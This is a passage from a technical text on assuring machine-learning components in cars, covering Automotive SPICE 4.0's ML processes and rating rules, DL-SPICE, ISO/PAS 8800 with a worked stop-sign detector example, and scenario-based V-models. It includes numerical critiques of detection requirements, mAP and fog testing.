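### Who integrates the model

The ordinary software processes, SWE.1 to SWE.6, follow the V-model's pairing of specifications and tests, and the ML processes branch off from them and rejoin them later:

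1. In SWE.1 (requirements analysis) and SWE.2 (architectural design), the software team specifies the pedestrian function and decides which part of it will use ML.
2. The ML team takes that part through MLE.1 to MLE.4, using data from SUP.11. Conventional code around the model, such as a routine that resizes images, goes through SWE.3 (detailed design and unit construction) and SWE.4 (unit verification).
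3. The software team receives the deployed model and integrates it with the other software in SWE.5, which covers component and integration verification.
4. In SWE.6, the team verifies the complete software against the software requirements.

The ML engineers' responsibility under these processes therefore ends with a tested model in the form that will run in the car. If a supplier sells only the model, the customer's requirements replace the software requirements, and someone else must integrate the model. An assessment of that supplier's ML processes provides no evidence about the integration.

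A good rating also does little to show compliance with ISO 26262. UL's *Automotive SPICE Pocket Guide* has a table of the ISO 26262 activities that each process supports. It lists activities for every software process, such as software unit testing for SWE.4, but the entry for the five ML processes is blank.

### Scoring SUP.11

Assessors rate achievement on a four-point scale. N (not achieved) means up to 15%, P (partially achieved) up to 50%, L (largely achieved) up to 85%, and F (fully achieved) above 85%. Assessors estimate the percentages by judgement and do not have to count anything.

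The assessors apply the scale to process attributes, which are features such as how well the company plans the process. The ratings determine a capability level from 0 to 5:

| Level | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0 Incomplete | None; the process does not achieve its purpose |
| 1 Performed | L or F for achieving the purpose of the process |
| 2 Managed | F for level 1; L or F for managing the work and for managing its work products |
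| 3 Established | F for everything below; L or F for defining a standard process and for applying it |
| 4 Predictable | F for everything below; L or F for quantitative analysis and for quantitative control |
| 5 Innovating | F for everything below; L or F for process innovation and for putting it into practice |

Most assessments in the car industry go no higher than level 3, and VDA gives no rating rules above it.

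Suppose a supplier of pedestrian detectors presents the following evidence for SUP.11. The findings are invented, but the practices are the official ones.

| Practice | What the assessor finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a data management system | A database records the source, version and status of every image, and the outside labelling firm works in it | F |
| Develop a quality approach | Written criteria cover label accuracy and completeness, but not bias | L |
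| Collect data | The images match the required mix of weather and daylight, but nobody checks whether the roads have changed since | L |
| Process data | Staff labelled all images according to the written rules | F |
| Assure data quality | Reviewers checked samples from two of the five image deliveries | P |
| Communicate the data | The training and test teams received a notice with every new version | F |

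The supplier also presents a report on bias, but the file's history shows that it was created two days before the assessment. VDA advises assessors to disregard such documents unless the late date has a plausible reason, so the quality approach stays at L.

VDA does not prescribe a formula for turning practice ratings into a rating of the process attribute. The assessor could reasonably conclude that the supplier works systematically but has some weaknesses, which corresponds to L and puts SUP.11 at level 1. It can't reach level 2, however well the supplier plans its data work, because level 2 requires an F for achieving the purpose. The supplier would first have to check the other three deliveries, write criteria for bias and start monitoring its sources. A stricter assessor might argue that unchecked labels undermine the whole process and rate it P, which would mean level 0.

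Averaging can hide one team's lack of a working process. If two teams carry out the same process in different ways, assessors can rate them separately and then combine the results. VDA recommends counting N, P, L and F as 0, 1, 2 and 3, taking the mean and rounding it, with halves rounded up. Suppose one team manages the daytime images perfectly (F) and another has no working process for the night images (N). The mean is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, or L, so the process as a whole reaches level 1.

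The assessors may weight the teams if they justify the weights in their report, and VDA mentions the criticality of a product part as one possible reason. If the night team counts for 70%, the mean falls to 0.9, which rounds to P, and the process is at level 0. The report must also give the separate ratings, so a carmaker can still see the night team's N.

The processes' ratings have little effect on one another. Under VDA's rules, an assessor may not lower the rating for training (MLE.3) merely because data management was rated partially achieved (P) or not achieved (N). This avoids penalizing a supplier twice for one weakness, but a good rating for MLE.3 does not mean that the model was trained on good data.

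### The draft revision

Version 4.1 revises both the model and the handbook. The April preview, VDA's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), keeps the names of all five ML processes. According to *What's Changing in Automotive SPICE* (2026), an article by the consultancy Omnex, both documents were still drafts in July and the changes to the model were evolutionary.

The draft handbook has one rating rule for each ML process:

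- MLE.1: the practice of specifying requirements gets at most a P if the data requirements leave out data characteristics or non-functional requirements, such as labelling quality.
- MLE.2: the practice of developing the architecture gets at most a P if the design leaves out something necessary to train, deploy or test the model.
- MLE.3: assessors may not lower the rating of a training plan for lacking separate training and validation data at the start if its validation method does not need them.
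- MLE.4: the practice of planning the tests gets at most a P if the team used the test data to make major changes to the model.
- SUP.11: assessors must lower the rating of the data system if it does not support a required activity.

The draft has only five rules for the ML processes, compared with 11 for change requests alone, so ratings of ML processes depend more on the individual assessor.

The MLE.4 rule matters most for safety, but it is weak. VDA itself warns that every optimisation leaks some information about the test data into the model, yet the rule covers only "major" changes and doesn't define "major". The whole process can also still be rated L (largely achieved) when one of its seven practices is rated P (partially achieved). A supplier could therefore tune its detector on the test images and still reach level 1. The accompanying text is more helpful, because it requires a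 team whose model fails the test to check that the test data are still reliable before reusing them, and possibly to replace them.

VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2023), a draft of the previous edition, already had a section on each ML process. The new edition adds material on AI assistance and maintenance. The AI assistance part covers engineers' use of AI tools to write code or documents, whether or not the car contains an ML component. Companies may use such tools, but they need clear criteria for handling the risks. Assessors might check, for example, whether a supplier keeps prompts and tool versions under version control.

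The maintenance part covers work after the start of production. VDA suggests that ML projects clarify which data they must keep for retraining and for verifying later releases. Recorded drives can contain personal data, so privacy rules may conflict with keeping everything. In that case, VDA wants the supplier to ensure that a selected group of maintainers can still access the data. These recommendations are not tied to a rating rule for ML.

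### What retraining requires

Automotive SPICE treats retraining like any other change. Under SUP.10, the process for change requests, engineers identify the work products that a change affects, assess the impact and get approval before implementing the change. Under the draft handbook, an analysis that ignores possible side effects cannot be rated F (fully achieved).

If a detector misses wheelchair users, the team would change the data requirements in MLE.1 and follow the traceability links to the training and test data. The ML requirements are also linked to the test plan and its results. Since retraining can change any of the detector's outputs, a complete list of side effects would include every earlier test result, and the team would have to repeat MLE.4 in full, although VDA does not state this explicitly.

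The ML processes require links between datasets and data requirements, but not between a trained model and the exact data used to train it. The team can record that link through configuration management (SUP.8), which groups matching versions of work products into baselines. An assessor who follows only the ML practices might not notice if the team had not done so.

Version 4.0 also has no process for monitoring a model on the road. The closest provision is a note in SUP.11 that monitoring data sources should include the operational design domain and may lead to new ML requirements.

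*Critical Analysis of ASPICE 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements* (Lami and Falcini, 2026) describes the new content as a first baseline. It credits the Automotive SPICE community with reacting in time, analyses the new processes against current ML practice, and offers the results to the community's working groups as input for the next improvements. Lami and Falcini are sympathetic critics, since both helped develop the 2017 W-model for cars and hoped to combine it with Automotive SPICE.

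### DL-SPICE, the American alternative

Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay (2023) wrote *DL-SPICE* to supplement Automotive SPICE with guidelines for suppliers of deep-learning components. They wrote it for USCAR, the joint research organisation of General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, and published version 3.0 in March 2023, eight months before Automotive SPICE 4.0.

They found the older Automotive SPICE insufficient because training data shape an ML component more than explicit rules do and the component's inputs vary so much. They therefore added a data-management phase to the V-model. The supplier documents where the data came from, how much it discarded in cleaning, who labelled the rest and how it checked the labels. The supplier also provides dataset statistics so the carmaker can see whether any kind of object or weather is poorly represented.

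The V also contains several loops, which Li and colleagues consider a major departure from Automotive SPICE. A team repeats the data, training and verification steps until the component meets its requirements, and again whenever problems appear on the road. This adds continuous monitoring to the usual software practice of continuous integration and deployment. The guidelines do not identify any test results that remain valid from one loop to the next.

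The supplier reports its work in a specification with eleven parts:

| Subject | Parts | Examples of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name and function; component requirements; feature context | Range, lighting and image blur within which the component must work; expected behaviour with dust on the lens |
| Development | Development method; dataset; model development | Sources of data; network layers; training settings and hardware |
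| Verification | Model verification | Results on test data, including unusual cases |
| Conversion | Target code generation; target code verification | Compression methods; loss of performance compared with the original model |
| Use in the car | Integrated feature validation; monitoring after deployment | Results for the whole feature; failures on the road, their causes and the resulting improvements |

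The carmaker and supplier share responsibility for the component requirements and for both parts that cover use in the car. The carmaker is responsible for integrating the component. Li and colleagues also recommend testing the component with objects likely to fool it, such as banners with pictures of people.

DL-SPICE has no rating scale or capability levels, and it focuses on function and performance, leaving safety mainly to other standards. Under DL-SPICE, poor performance on an under-represented class may be acceptable if nobody expects high performance on it, which is risky for a pedestrian detector. Wheelchair users are rare in most datasets, so a carmaker has to state explicitly how well it expects the detector to perform on them.

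Automotive SPICE 4.0 has since closed much of the gap with DL-SPICE by adding a dedicated data process and tests of both the trained and the converted model. DL-SPICE still goes further on monitoring, and under it the carmaker receives technical evidence about the component itself. An Automotive SPICE assessor sees only samples of such evidence and uses them to rate the process.

### What a carmaker can ask for

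The two approaches combine well. A carmaker buying a pedestrian detector could ask for:

- An assessment that explicitly includes MLE.1 to MLE.4 and SUP.11. These processes are optional. In VDA's recommended scope, whoever commissions the assessment adds at least one of four modules (system, software, hardware or ML) to a basic set. A supplier could therefore present good ratings without anyone having looked at its data.
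- Separate ratings for each process, team and site, with the assessors' explanations of the weaknesses.
- The data requirements, together with statistics and samples of the actual data if the supplier will not hand over all of it.
- Test results for each condition, such as rainy nights, for both the trained model and the version that runs in the car.
- A further test on images that the carmaker has collected and the supplier has never seen.
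- A list of reused networks, public datasets and open-source software, with their licences.
- An agreement on who monitors the detector after sale, which data the supplier keeps for retraining and who may use them.

Li and colleagues also expect the carmaker to provide the requirements, a description of the vehicle feature and the performance targets. If the carmaker asks only for "reliable pedestrian detection", a supplier can choose convenient targets and still satisfy all five processes.

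### The paperwork complaint

A common complaint about process models is that suppliers end up writing documents for assessors instead of improving the product. The ML processes give this complaint some support, since nine of their 31 base practices are about tracing work products to each other or informing people. Levels 2 and 3 add more planning, reviewing and standardising, none of which directly makes a pedestrian detector more accurate.

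VDA replies that the practices are not a mandatory checklist and that companies decide on the form of their documents. For example, a ticket in a tracking system can serve as a work package. Assessors should also look at content, for instance by asking an engineer to explain a design and comparing the explanation with the tests. Li and colleagues respond to the same concern by keeping DL-SPICE "rather lightweight" while suppliers and carmakers gain experience.

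Documentation also has a practical use, because the people who maintain a car's software may never have met those who developed it. VDA gives the example of a requirement that mentions "30 degrees", which a European engineer would probably read as Celsius and an American as Fahrenheit. Documentation is even more necessary for a trained model, because nobody can reconstruct from its weights which images it learned from.

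This reply is a better argument for good records than for high capability levels. Because each company chooses its own working method, the same level can represent different practices. Researchers have tried one such method, a product process adapted from Automotive SPICE, in two projects. A carmaker that suspects a supplier of writing records only to satisfy the assessor could pick a detector released a year earlier and ask the supplier to provide its training data, settings and test results, then train it again.

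## ISO/PAS 8800 and a worked traffic-sign example

An Automotive SPICE assessor judges how a supplier works, but a carmaker also has to argue that the detector it buys is safe. In December 2024, ISO published guidance on that argument, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It contains one lifecycle for AI components in production vehicles and another for their data. A month later, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example by Richard Hawkins, the AMLAS guidance's first author. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a component that has to find stop signs. The example is detailed enough to check with arithmetic, and in several places a team could meet the final requirement while missing the requirement it was derived from.

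### Status and revision

PAS stands for publicly available specification, a format that ISO can publish faster than an International Standard because it needs less international agreement. ISO/PAS 8800 contains requirements and advice, with examples in eight informative annexes. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not go into specific methods such as deep neural networks.

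ISO keeps the requirements general, arguing that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to prescribe in detail which features of a process or product make the remaining risk acceptable. Each company has to build an assurance argument, also called a safety case, for its own project.

As of early December 2026, the 2024 edition is still current, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO considered a new PAS in two parts, abandoned that plan, and on 7 October 2026 registered two parts of a full International Standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts. Part 2 will contain the AI safety lifecycle and general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will add the details for machine learning. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives June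 2026 as the start of work on an ISO technical report with use cases.

### How it fits with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, so engineers still rate the car's hazards under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and derive the AI component's safety requirements from that work. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends the clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance and does not need to sense its surroundings.

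Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and to the trained model. ISO 26262 applies to the rest of the car's electronics and to any hand-written code inside the AI system, such as a routine that resizes images.

A component can need this treatment even if it has no ASIL. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give the example of a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the component that detects motorways mistakes a parallel road for one, the car may offer hands-off driving where it does not work safely. The team rated this error 2 for each of severity, exposure and controllability, which gives QM, the category without special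 safety requirements. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

Abbaspour and colleagues then derive nine requirements for the component. It must compute its confidence at least five times a second and answer correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. If it gives an answer each time it computes its confidence, it gives 180,000 answers in ten hours, of which 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 to be wrong. The limit of one error would therefore make the 99% requirement redundant, unless a "false classification" means something other than one wrong answer. The requirements do not define the term.

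One example of a risk target for the whole system is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet this target, other safeguards would have to keep 999 out of every 1,000 false classifications from causing an undesired event.

Before the AI team can start, someone has to divide the acceptable risk for the car into error rates for the AI component. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already done this, which they say is not the case for Level 3 systems.

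### The AI safety lifecycle

Hawkins sets out what ISO requires in four phases of the lifecycle:

| Phase | Main work | Work products |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety requirements | Define the possible inputs; refine the requirements that come from the car | Input space definition; AI safety requirements; known weaknesses and the inputs on which they occur |
| Design | Choose and justify the AI technology; add safeguards in the architecture and the development process; train the model | Architecture; development process; finished component |
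| Data | Define a lifecycle for the datasets; look for gaps that could make the component unsafe | Dataset lifecycle; dataset requirements; evidence from each stage and from the safety analysis |
| Verification and validation | Test the component alone, then the whole AI system, then the AI system inside the car's larger system | Verification report; integrated AI system; validation report |

The team also carries out a safety analysis of the AI system and checks that its training software and other tools are trustworthy. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes developing the safety argument as an activity that spans the entire lifecycle. A company that wrote the argument at the end could only defend decisions it had already made.

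ISO requires the AI team to report back when the component does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only for some inputs. For example, if a pedestrian detector is unreliable in thick fog, the vehicle engineers can take thick fog out of the ODD or add a sensor that copes better with it. Skoglund and colleagues list other reasons for going back, including a lack of suitable data and too little evidence for the claims in the argument. The V-model has always allowed engineers to revise a requirement, but here ISO expects such revisions as a normal part of development.

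A phase ends when its work products exist and the team has justified them. Every component test needs pass/fail criteria, but ISO does not prescribe the numbers. CARIAD noted that ISO also does not define how an AI system reaches a given ASIL. ISO recommends deriving tests with a suitable combination of four methods from the software part of ISO 26262: analysing the requirements, grouping similar inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. Grouping inputs gives only weak evidence for a neural network, as it does under ISO 26262, but ISO also requires evidence that the component has no unintended behaviour.

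After release, the company collects data from the road, evaluates the risk and takes countermeasures, which may include retraining. It also periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, any modified AI system needs a new approval before it goes back on the road, so even a small retraining needs its own release decision. The links that ISO requires between AI safety requirements and dataset requirements help the team find what a change affects.

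### A lifecycle for the data

The datasets have a V of their own. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe its six stages:

1. Requirements: the team works out from the AI safety requirements and the ODD what the data must contain.
2. Design: it decides how to record or generate the data, which extra information to store with each image, and how to separate training data from test data.
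3. Implementation: it collects, generates and labels the data.
4. Verification: it checks the dataset against the dataset requirements.
5. Validation: it checks that the dataset suits its purpose, for example by testing in realistic scenarios.
6. Maintenance: it updates the dataset when the roads, the car or the requirements change.

ISO lists nine properties from which a team can derive further requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that information must not leak from one dataset to another. A team breaks this rule if it puts one video frame in the training data and the next in the test data, and it can also do so by recording both sets on the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and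 test recordings often revisit the same places. When the researchers separated the recordings by location, the scores of models that draw road maps from sensor data fell significantly.

The main addition to the schemes built on ISO 26262 is a safety analysis of the data during the first three stages. Engineers already analyse how a brake or a computer could fail, and here they apply the same methods to a dataset. One of them, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), uses short guide words to prompt people to think of possible problems. For a pedestrian detector, part of the result might look like this:

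| Guide word | Problem in the data | Possible effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No wheelchair users at night | The detector misses them in the dark | Record volunteers on a closed road at night |
| Less | Few pedestrians closer than 10 metres | The detector loses a person just before a collision | Record close encounters with dummies |
| Wrong | Labels that enclose the wheelchair but not the person | The car misjudges the person's size and position | Write a new labelling rule and correct the old labels |

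Each countermeasure becomes a new dataset requirement. HAZOP takes a lot of work and depends on what the analysts can imagine. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend combining it with three other methods. A fault tree traces an accident back to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines each step, such as labelling, for possible failures. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines interactions for problems, as when the roads change but nobody tells the people who maintain the data.

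The verification examples are less convincing. One requirement calls for at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and validation. A dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels, so the check would catch a batch that missed the labelling step. But 10,000 labelled images of one empty street would pass. The team would have to rely on the reviewers to check whether 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, and the example gives no method for deciding this.

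Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden, and the corresponding test rejects a sample at 70.1%. This limit makes the labels more reliable, since people find it hard to label a pedestrian when only an arm is visible. However, a child stepping out from between parked cars is often more than 70% hidden at first. If the ODD includes streets with parked cars, a dataset that follows this rule has no examples of the moment when early detection would help most.

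### From missed stop signs to one score

In the BSI example, a car uses a camera to recognise traffic signs. Conventional code adjusts the images and may reject any that are too dark or noisy. The ML component draws a box around each sign and labels it. Other software combines the results with information from other sources and decides whether to brake.

The vehicle engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They derive three safety requirements for the component from this limit, the number of frames that show each sign, and how far away the car must start braking. The AI team then turns these into two requirements on the model.

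| Source | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle analysis | A maximum number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Safety requirement 1 | Detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres |
| Safety requirement 2 | Limit false detections where there is no stop sign |
| Safety requirement 3 | Place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
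| ML requirement 1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| ML requirement 2 | Reach that score across listed weather, light and damage conditions |

Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses, the frame rate or the car's speed, so a reader cannot recalculate the 95% or the 80 metres. A rough check suggests that 80 metres is enough in a town but not on a faster road. A car braking comfortably, at 2 metres per second squared, needs *v*²/(2 × 2) metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second, which is 48 metres from 50 km/h and about 95 metres from 70 km/h.

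A more serious problem with the 95% figure is that it is calculated over frames, but the car must stop at signs. Suppose the car passes 100 stop signs and the camera records 60 frames of each from within 80 metres, about what ten frames a second would give at 50 km/h. A component that scores 95% misses 300 of these 6,000 frames. If it misses three frames of every sign, the car still sees all the signs in time. If it misses all 60 frames of five signs, the car drives through five junctions without stopping.

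Misses in consecutive images tend to come in runs, so treating the frames as independent makes the requirement look safer than it is. If the frames were independent, five misses in a row would have a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The SMIRK project partly addressed this by limiting repeated misses in five consecutive images. A requirement on whole signs would be more direct, for example that the car recognises at least 999 of every 1,000 signs before it has to start braking. To support that with 95% confidence, a team would need to test about 3,000 different signs without a miss.

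Safety requirement 2 is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that it must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames. At ten frames a second, it could still report up to 360 false stop signs an hour, which the decision software would have to filter out. But a supplier could also read the requirement as a ban on false detections with more than 99% confidence. The component could then report a non-existent sign in every frame at 98% confidence and still comply.

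### What the single score leaves out

Mean average precision (mAP) combines two measures. Recall is the share of real signs that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If developers lower the confidence at which the model reports a sign, recall usually rises and precision falls. Average precision summarises the whole trade-off as the area under a curve,

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

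where *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. The mean is then taken over the classes of sign. A perfect detector scores 1.

Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 92% of frames with no false alarms but misses it in the other 8% at every confidence setting. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92 and counts as 0 beyond that, so its average precision is 0.92. This meets the target of 0.90, but the detector fails safety requirement 1 because its recall can never reach 95%.

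Averaging over classes can hide a much worse result on a single class. If a model scores 0.92 on 42 classes and only 0.10 on stop signs, its mean over all 43 is still just above 0.90. Hawkins avoids this by writing the requirement for stop signs specifically, but a team that copied 0.90 from its usual all-class report would not notice the problem.

Position is the hardest requirement to express through the score. As in SMIRK, a box is scored by its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled one, whereas safety requirement 3 is in metres. If an object *W* metres wide at a distance of *d* metres appears 1,000 × *W*/*d* pixels wide to the camera, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide is about 9.4 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the model draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the IoU is still 0.82, well above the common threshold of 0.5. But software that estimates distance from the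 size of the box would place the sign at 72 metres, an error of almost 8 metres.

At 80 metres, a sideways error of 1.2 metres shifts the predicted box by 15 pixels, so it would not touch the true box at all. The overlap measure is therefore stricter than necessary on sideways errors and far too lenient on distance errors. A map or a lidar sensor could correct the distance, but safety requirement 3 applies to the AI system's own output.

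Hawkins asks the team to show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, the team needs the converse, that every box which breaks the limit has too little overlap, and the example of the distant sign shows that this can be false. The simplest remedy is to use mAP to compare candidate models and to test the three safety requirements separately before release.

### Five data requirements

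The AI team derives its data requirements from the two ML requirements, using the same four headings as AMLAS. The example uses about 52,000 camera images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign.

| Data requirement | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Relevance: the images represent those from the car's own camera | Confirms that the recording camera has comparable performance and the same resolution |
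| Relevance: all signs exist on UK roads | Removes signs that the UK does not use |
| Accuracy: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trains the people who label the images and checks random samples |
| Balance: every type of UK sign has the same number of samples | Merges rare warnings about wildlife into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness: samples exist for every viable combination of conditions | Finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones |

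The relevance checks do not account for which side of the road people drive on. Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so most signs will be on the other side of the image and in front of different backgrounds. A detector may cope with this, but comparing cameras cannot show whether it does. Mirroring the German images would not fully solve the problem, because it would also reverse the word on the stop sign.

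None of the five requirements covers independence, although it is one of ISO's nine properties. The team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, but Hawkins does not specify how it chooses them. If it chooses at random and the images come from video, many test images will show the same sign as a training image taken a fraction of a second before or after. The images may also show few physical signs. With 30 frames of each sign, for example, 52,000 images would show only about 1,700 signs, or about 40 per class.

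As in AMLAS, people who took no part in development create the verification data. Hawkins does not want these balanced like the development data.

### Counting the conditions

The second ML requirement lists six conditions in which the score must hold:

| Condition | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
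| Surrounding light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

Together they have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes. The completeness requirement calls for samples of each viable combination. Some combinations are not viable, but even if the 52,000 images were spread perfectly evenly, at least 30% of the combinations would have to be impossible for each of the others to have one image. The 20% of images set aside for internal testing contains about one image for every seven combinations.

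A team needs roughly 456 independent images of each combination, rather than one, to estimate a detection rate of about 95% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Covering all 1,728 combinations would take about 790,000 images for stop signs alone.

A team can reduce this by testing interactions among a few conditions at a time. Covering every pair of levels takes at least 16 combinations, since rain and fog alone have 16 pairs, and covering every trio takes at least 64. With 456 images for each of 64 combinations, the team would need about 29,000 images of stop signs, a large but realistic number. The dataset would still leave out some combinations of four or more conditions, so experts would have to add the ones they consider dangerous.

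Hawkins uses expert judgement in this way for the verification data. The team adds images of the extremes of each condition and of combinations that are difficult for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign together. Where it has no real images of these cases, it alters existing ones.

The team also fills gaps in the development data with artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checks random samples of them. If the verification team used the same generator for rain, a model that had learned to recognise signs in that generator's rain but not in real rain could still score well.

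### Choosing a model and testing it in haze

The team starts from a network that an autonomous truck has already used, because training an existing network further takes fewer resources than training a new one. It trains many candidate YOLO networks, the type SMIRK also used, and records its choices and the reasons for them in a development log. The truck's camera is probably mounted higher than a car's, and the team needs to check the network's original training images against the new verification data in case some appear in both.

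From the candidates that meet both ML requirements on the internal test data, the team selects a Pareto-optimal model, meaning one for which no other candidate has both fewer missed signs and fewer false detections. Hawkins calls this the best trade-off, but there are usually several such models. Suppose one misses the sign in 3% of frames and gives false detections in 1.2%, while another misses it in 4.5% and gives false detections in 0.6%. Neither is better on both measures, but only the second meets safety requirements 1 and 2, on the more likely reading of requirement 2. The team should therefore check the candidates against those requirements before considering the trade-off.

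Hawkins reports a verification result for fog, which is especially difficult for the car's camera. The team uses a method called DeepCert to add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images, and finds that the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

How much fog that represents depends on the formula. A common way to imitate haze is to blend each pixel with the colour of the fog,

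x′ = (1 − ε) x + ε f

where *x* is the original pixel, *f* is the fog colour and ε is the haze level. At 0.5, the sign keeps half its contrast. In real fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and a common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% is left. If the test works like this formula, a haze level of 0.5 for a sign 80 metres away corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog.

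When visibility is 100 metres, a sign 80 metres away keeps only about 9% of its contrast, which is a haze level of 0.91. The haze level falls to 0.5 only when the car is within 23 metres of the sign, which is too close to stop comfortably from 50 km/h. The passed test would therefore not cover thick fog unless the car slowed down a great deal.

The list of conditions rates fog as "low", "medium" or "high" but does not define these levels in metres, so nobody can tell whether a haze level of 0.5 satisfies the requirement for high fog. Hawkins also wants the component to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but reports no measurements of human drivers. The haze test changes one condition at a time, so it cannot show how the model performs when fog and low light occur together.

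A shortfall of this kind should go back to the vehicle engineers. Hawkins suggests that they might limit the system to a certain level of fog, or that the AI team might add requirements, data or design measures. The example covers only one pass through the lifecycle and ends with verification, so it includes neither operation on the road nor retraining. It also omits some of ISO's requirements. At the end of each step, Hawkins adds a piece to a diagram of claims and evidence, which shows how the assurance argument grows. The five pieces together cover the requirements, data, model and tests.

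### A battery estimator

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that does not perceive the road. Skoglund and colleagues at RISE, which also worked on SMIRK, examined a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases catch fire. They propose a simple conventional monitor that can block the estimate when the voltage or temperature indicates danger. ISO 26262 covers the monitor, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network, and ISO 21448 is unnecessary because the system has no complex sensors.

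They then tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs by forcing one bit at a time of each 64-bit input to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge cycle. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Forcing temperature bits to 0 changed the input data the most but the estimates the least, so the size of an input error does not reliably predict its effect.

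Some of these faults would be easy to catch. The network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so if the eleventh bit of the value 0.4 is stuck at 1, a range check would reject the resulting 1.6. If the third bit is stuck at 0, the value drops almost to zero but stays within the range, so the car would have to compare the reading with its other sensors or with the previous reading.

The evidence is limited because other researchers had trained the network on only six discharge cycles, and the experiment used data from a battery at 25 °C. It tested faulty inputs but not gaps in the training data, such as old or cold batteries. Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for future work, so the results show how wrong the estimate can become but not whether the monitor would stop the car from overcharging the battery.

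## V-models built on scenarios and simulated data

ISO/PAS 8800 applies once engineers have worked out what a learned component must achieve for the car to be safe. Two German proposals start earlier, with the roads and traffic the car will meet, and cover the whole vehicle. The VVM project (Verification and Validation Methods) organises the V-model around classes of traffic scenario. The iterative data-based V-model, from the universities of Erlangen-Nürnberg and Ulm, is built around datasets, most of which come from a simulator.

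### From motorways to city junctions

An automated car will meet more combinations of road, weather and traffic than anyone could test by driving. PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, therefore based its tests on scenarios, which are descriptions of short traffic situations. It focused on Level 3 and 4 driving on motorways (Galbas, 2020). *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018) outlines the procedure for a car that cuts in from the next lane. Engineers start with a rough storyboard, turn it into a precise description of a class of cut-ins, and test individual cases from that class. They analyse the critical cases and enter them in a chart that adds up the risk from cut-ins, overtaking and other events.

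The VVM project applied this approach to Level 4 and 5 cars in cities between 2019 and 2023. It had a budget of 47 million euros, according to Galbas, and 21 partners, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *Joint project on verification and validation methods completed*. PEGASUS had concentrated on testing, whereas VVM also used the scenarios to specify and design the car.

### One hidden cyclist, down and up the V

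Dörr, Bollmann and colleagues (2024), in *VVM*, the final report of the car-parts maker ZF, describe the example that connected the project's work, in which a car drives straight on at a T-junction while parked cars hide a cyclist. A description in words like this is a functional scenario. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, for example a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h and a cyclist who becomes visible 10 to 40 metres ahead. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, so a computer or a test driver can run it.

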